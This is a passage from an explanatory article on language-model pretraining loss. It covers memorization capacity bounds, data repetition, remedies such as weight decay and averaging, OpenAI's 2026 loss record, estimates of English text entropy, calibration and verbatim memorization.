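During a single pass through the data, the training program computes the loss on each batch before updating the model on it, so the recorded loss is a held-out loss. A model could get a lower loss than the true distribution only on text it has already learned from, and the model's size limits how much lower.

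The limit follows from Markov's inequality. Treat the whole corpus as one outcome. Under the true distribution, the chance that one given candidate makes the corpus K/δ times as probable as the truth does is at most δ/K. With K candidates, the chance that any of them manages it is at most δ. So with probability 1 − δ, no candidate's average training loss is more than

$$\frac{\ln(K/\delta)}{n}$$

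below that of the true distribution. If DeepSeek-V3 stores each parameter in 16 bits, K is 2 to the power of about 11 trillion, and the bound is 0.51 nats per token.

Real networks store much less than 16 bits per parameter. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*, trained transformers on random sequences, which contain no pattern to learn, so any drop in loss below that of a uniform guess had to come from memorization. Capacity levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter, and doubling the precision of the parameters raised it only from 3.5 to 3.8. At 3.6 bits, DeepSeek-V3 could lower its training loss to at most 0.12 nats per token below that of the true distribution, and only by using all its capacity to memorize the training data.

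Min's 1.5-billion-parameter network, trained on one billion tokens, could save 3.7 nats per token by the same arithmetic. That is more than its entire loss, so the network had room to store its whole training set.

### When the text runs out

Developers may soon have to train in conditions closer to Min's. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) reports that each year the supply of web text grows by about 3%, while the computing power used for pretraining grows fourfold. Developers can then use more computation only by training on the same text again, and a loss recorded on the second pass is no longer a held-out loss.

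Kim and colleagues simulated this shortage with 200 million tokens. The held-out loss of 300-million-parameter networks fell over the first passes through the data, then rose. Larger networks helped little. With the number of passes tuned for each size, a 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than a 600-million-parameter one, contrary to the scaling law.

Much stronger *weight decay*, which shrinks the parameters a little at every step, restored the usual pattern, with held-out loss falling steadily with model size towards a fitted limit of 3.43 nats. The best setting for the largest models was 3.2, compared with the customary 0.1. Training several networks from different random seeds and averaging their log-probabilities worked even better.

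| Recipe, each using the same 200 million tokens | Limit of the held-out loss |
|---|---|
| One network of unlimited size, with tuned weight decay | 3.43 |
| Average of unlimited networks, 300 million parameters each | 3.34 |
| The same average, with settings tuned for averaging | 3.27 |

The averaged model's probabilities are proportional to the geometric mean of its members' probabilities, so its loss on any outcome equals the members' average loss plus ln Z, where Z is the sum of those geometric means over all outcomes. A geometric mean is never larger than the ordinary mean, so Z is at most 1, ln Z is at most zero, and averaging never gives a higher loss than the members' average. The gain is larger when the members disagree more. If two models give a fair coin heads probabilities of 0.45 and 0.55, each has an expected loss 0.005 nats above the minimum, and their average reaches the minimum.

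Averaging worked best with more training passes and less weight decay, so each network overfitted more. Kim and colleagues estimate that the standard recipe would need about five times as much text to match their best combination of large networks and averaging. They also trained a single 300-million-parameter network to imitate an average of eight networks, and it kept 83% of the improvement.

Min found another remedy, a smaller *batch size* (the number of text sequences processed before each update). Small batches make the updates noisier, which seems to delay overfitting. For the 1.5-billion-parameter network, cutting the batch from 512 sequences to 64 lowered the best held-out loss from 3.124 to 2.977 and raised the useful number of passes from 8 to 20. With 512 sequences, training loss eventually fell below that of the smaller batch while held-out loss rose. Cutting documents into new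 blocks on every pass, together with changes to the network's token tables, brought held-out loss to 2.946 after 32 passes. The smallest network kept improving for 240 passes.

These remedies are slow. Extrapolating from the experiments, Min estimates that a 70-billion-parameter model trained on ten trillion tokens of text could take over 20 years to reach its best stopping point. Larger batches would shorten the run but raise the loss.

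Repeating part of a corpus can harm a model more than that part's share of training would suggest. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, kept the length of training fixed and devoted 10% of it to a pool of repeated documents. The damage was greatest at an intermediate number of repeats. For a model with 344 million parameters, the worst case was a pool of about 4.5 million tokens repeated about 155 times, which left the model no better than one trained on unrepeated text with two thirds of the computation. Discarding the repeated tokens would have reduced the computation by only about a tenth.

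The change in the target distribution is far too small to explain this. A perfect learner of the altered corpus would give each ordinary document at least 0.9 times its true probability, which would add at most 0.105 nats of loss over the whole document. On the paper's fitted curve, the worst case added about 0.08 nats per token. The likelier cause is limited capacity. A few repeats of a large pool are almost as good as fresh text, and a tiny pool takes few parameters to store, but in between the model uses many parameters to store the pool. Chudnovsky and colleagues found the same hump in a linear regression that included only some of the relevant variables, so it is not specific to transformers. In the language models, the most harmful number of repeats fell almost in inverse proportion to model size, from about 1,400 at 34 million parameters.

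Moderate repetition of good text is much safer. Earlier work found that up to about four passes over the same text were nearly as good as new text. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that the effect varies strongly by subject, and that repeated mathematics can largely replace new mathematics. Another approach is to vary the text. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that language models trained to restore corrupted text overfit repeated data much less than next-token predictors do, and it tests similar alterations in the training of next-token predictors.

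### OpenAI's loss record

Published losses for the strongest models were rare until 22 November 2026, when OpenAI released its record of losses for 13 base models. On one fixed held-out set of the company's own code, the loss falls from 0.99 nats for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 to below 0.8 for recent models.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted the record with two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year before that date and by about 0.156 a year after it, seven times as fast.

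The scaling law suggests the opposite, because each further gain takes more text and computation than the last. One explanation is that the steep line reflects a backlog of improvements, in which case it may soon flatten. In the forum post *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described the model of about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Mowshowitz also notes little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. The record alone is not enough to test this explanation, because it does not include the amount of computation or text used to train each model.

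OpenAI acknowledges that the held-out set is small, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart may not correct for the new tokenizer OpenAI adopted with GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer split the same code into 5% fewer tokens, a score of 0.91 would become 0.96 even if the model assigned the code the same probability. Such a shift could make progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o look smaller than it was, but it would not produce a steep fall in 2026.

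The philosopher Toby Ord raised a different objection, that recent models train on more code. The guarantee is only that training approaches the distribution of the training corpus, and the test, OpenAI's private code, has a different distribution. If a developer doubles the share of code in the corpus, the training distribution moves closer to the test distribution, and the score improves even if the model is no closer to the distribution it trained on.

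The choice of text seems to have a limited effect on comparisons between models. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the losses of 19 open-weight models on web text, code and a mixture of other material, all written after the models' training data ended, and adjusted for their tokenizers. The losses on the three kinds of text correlated strongly. But much of the improvement in capability does not show up in a base model's loss. Among models with equal losses, later ones scored higher on a general capability index by 6.9 points a year, about half the rate at which the best open-weight models improved.

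Kaplan (2026) published a loss curve for Anthropic's models on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and stated that loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that OpenAI's losses broke their trend while two capability indices did not. METR researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, which might explain the difference.

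### The entropy of text

Converting any of these losses into a distance from the true distribution requires knowing the entropy of the text. A model's loss on new text gives only an upper bound on this entropy, and a lower bound is much harder to obtain. For example, on a web page that lists 10,000 digits of π, a model that has not learned to compute π loses about 2.3 nats per digit, the same as if the digits were random, even though they are fully determined. Measuring loss therefore cannot distinguish unpredictable text from text that a better model could predict.

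Claude Shannon made the first serious attempt to estimate the entropy of English in 1951, using human readers. A reader guessed the next letter of a text until they got it right. If fᵢ is the share of letters that took i guesses, the entropy in bits per letter is at most −Σ fᵢ log₂ fᵢ. If the reader always guesses in order of true probability, the entropy is at least Σ i(fᵢ − fᵢ₊₁) log₂ i. For example, if 80% of letters take such a reader one guess and 20% take two, the entropy is between 0.40 and 0.72 bits per letter. Shannon's readers, who could see the previous hundred letters, gave a range of 0.6 to 1.3 bits per letter.

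In 1978 Thomas Cover and Roger King had subjects bet money on the next letter instead of guessing it. They inferred the subjects' probabilities from the growth of their stakes and estimated the entropy of English at about 1.3 bits per character. Peter Brown and colleagues at IBM used a model based on word triples in 1992 and found an upper limit of 1.75. In 2018 Shuntaro Takahashi and Kumiko Tanaka-Ishii fitted curves to the losses of neural networks and extrapolated to unlimited training text and context, which gave 1.12. A group led by Chandra Shekhara Kaushik Valmeekam measured 0.71 in 2023 with Meta's seven-billion-parameter LLaMA. The test text came from Wikipedia, which is also in LLaMA's training data, so that figure is probably too low for new text.

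The floor of a scaling law is sometimes used to estimate the entropy, although it also contains any error that larger networks and more text of the same kind would not remove. At four characters per token, Chinchilla's floor of 1.69 nats per token is about 0.6 bits per character, at the bottom of Shannon's range. The floor's value also depends heavily on the fit. Chudnovsky and colleagues obtained 2.365 nats per token on a different corpus from six small models, and describe three unknowns as about the most that six points can determine. In their formula, halving the remaining distance to the floor takes nine times as much computation, so the floor is always an extrapolation far beyond the data. A better training method can also go below an earlier method's limit, as Kim and colleagues showed by finding three limits for the same 200 million tokens.

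When a later model improves on an earlier one, the earlier model's error must have been at least as large as the improvement. If OpenAI's scores are comparable, GPT-4 was at least 0.15 nats per token from the true distribution on that code, because a later model beat it by that amount.

### Checking the recovered probabilities

We can test whether a model matches the true distribution in some respects without knowing that distribution's entropy. One is calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. OpenAI tested this on multiple-choice exam questions in its 2023 report on GPT-4. The average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy rose from 0.7 percentage points after pretraining to 7.4 after reinforcement learning. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had found that large models were well calibrated on such questions if the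 format was right, and that calibration improved with size.

These results fit the theory, in which log loss penalises miscalibration, and they support one of the conditions behind the lower bounds on hallucination. But they are weak evidence that the model has the right distribution. On a test where the four answers are equally often correct, a model that gives every answer 25% is perfectly calibrated, even though it cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. Multiple-choice letters are also a tiny part of what a language model predicts, and by the chain rule, matching the true distribution requires correct probabilities after every stretch of text.

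A broader check is to compare statistics of generated and human text, such as word frequencies, text length and vocabulary growth. Clara Meister and Ryan Cotterell did this in 2021 and found that the neural models of the time reproduced only some of these statistics. For vocabulary growth, a sampling method that discards unlikely words matched human text better than sampling from the model's own distribution. If the model had learned the true distribution, discarding unlikely words would not have improved the match.

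### Text stored word for word

A model that had recovered the true distribution would not give extra probability to a passage merely because it was in the training sample. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested this in 2022 by giving models the opening of a training passage and checking whether the most probable continuation matched the original. GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, reproduced at least 1% of its training set. The share rose with model size, the length of the opening and the number of copies of the passage in the corpus.

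The capacity measured by Morris and colleagues rules out memorising much larger shares of the biggest training sets. At 3.6 bits per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 could hold about 2.5 trillion bits. If storing a token takes about 2.6 bits beyond what general patterns predict, as the Chinchilla formula implies at that size, storing about 6% of its training corpus would use all of that capacity. Morris and colleagues also found that models stored individual passages until they reached capacity. With larger training sets, the models stored less of each passage and began to generalise.

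Language models memorize some texts much more than others. A. Feder Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models*, gave models 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability of the exact next 50. For about 42% of the first Harry Potter novel, Llama 3.1 70B gave the original continuation a probability above one half, which means an average loss below 0.014 nats per token. The Chinchilla formula gives about 1.9 for typical web text. The same model memorized very little of most other books.

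Such recall is sometimes correct. Web pages quote famous novels so often that, after 50 tokens of Harry Potter, the most likely next token in real web text is the next word of the book. A model that recovers the true distribution may therefore have to give that word a probability near one. The model fails more clearly when it reproduces a passage that appeared only once in its training data, even though the context would allow many other continuations. Telling the two cases apart requires training a second model without the passage. The difference between the probabilities the two models give the passage shows how much that one document contributed. Few researchers can afford to do this for the largest models.
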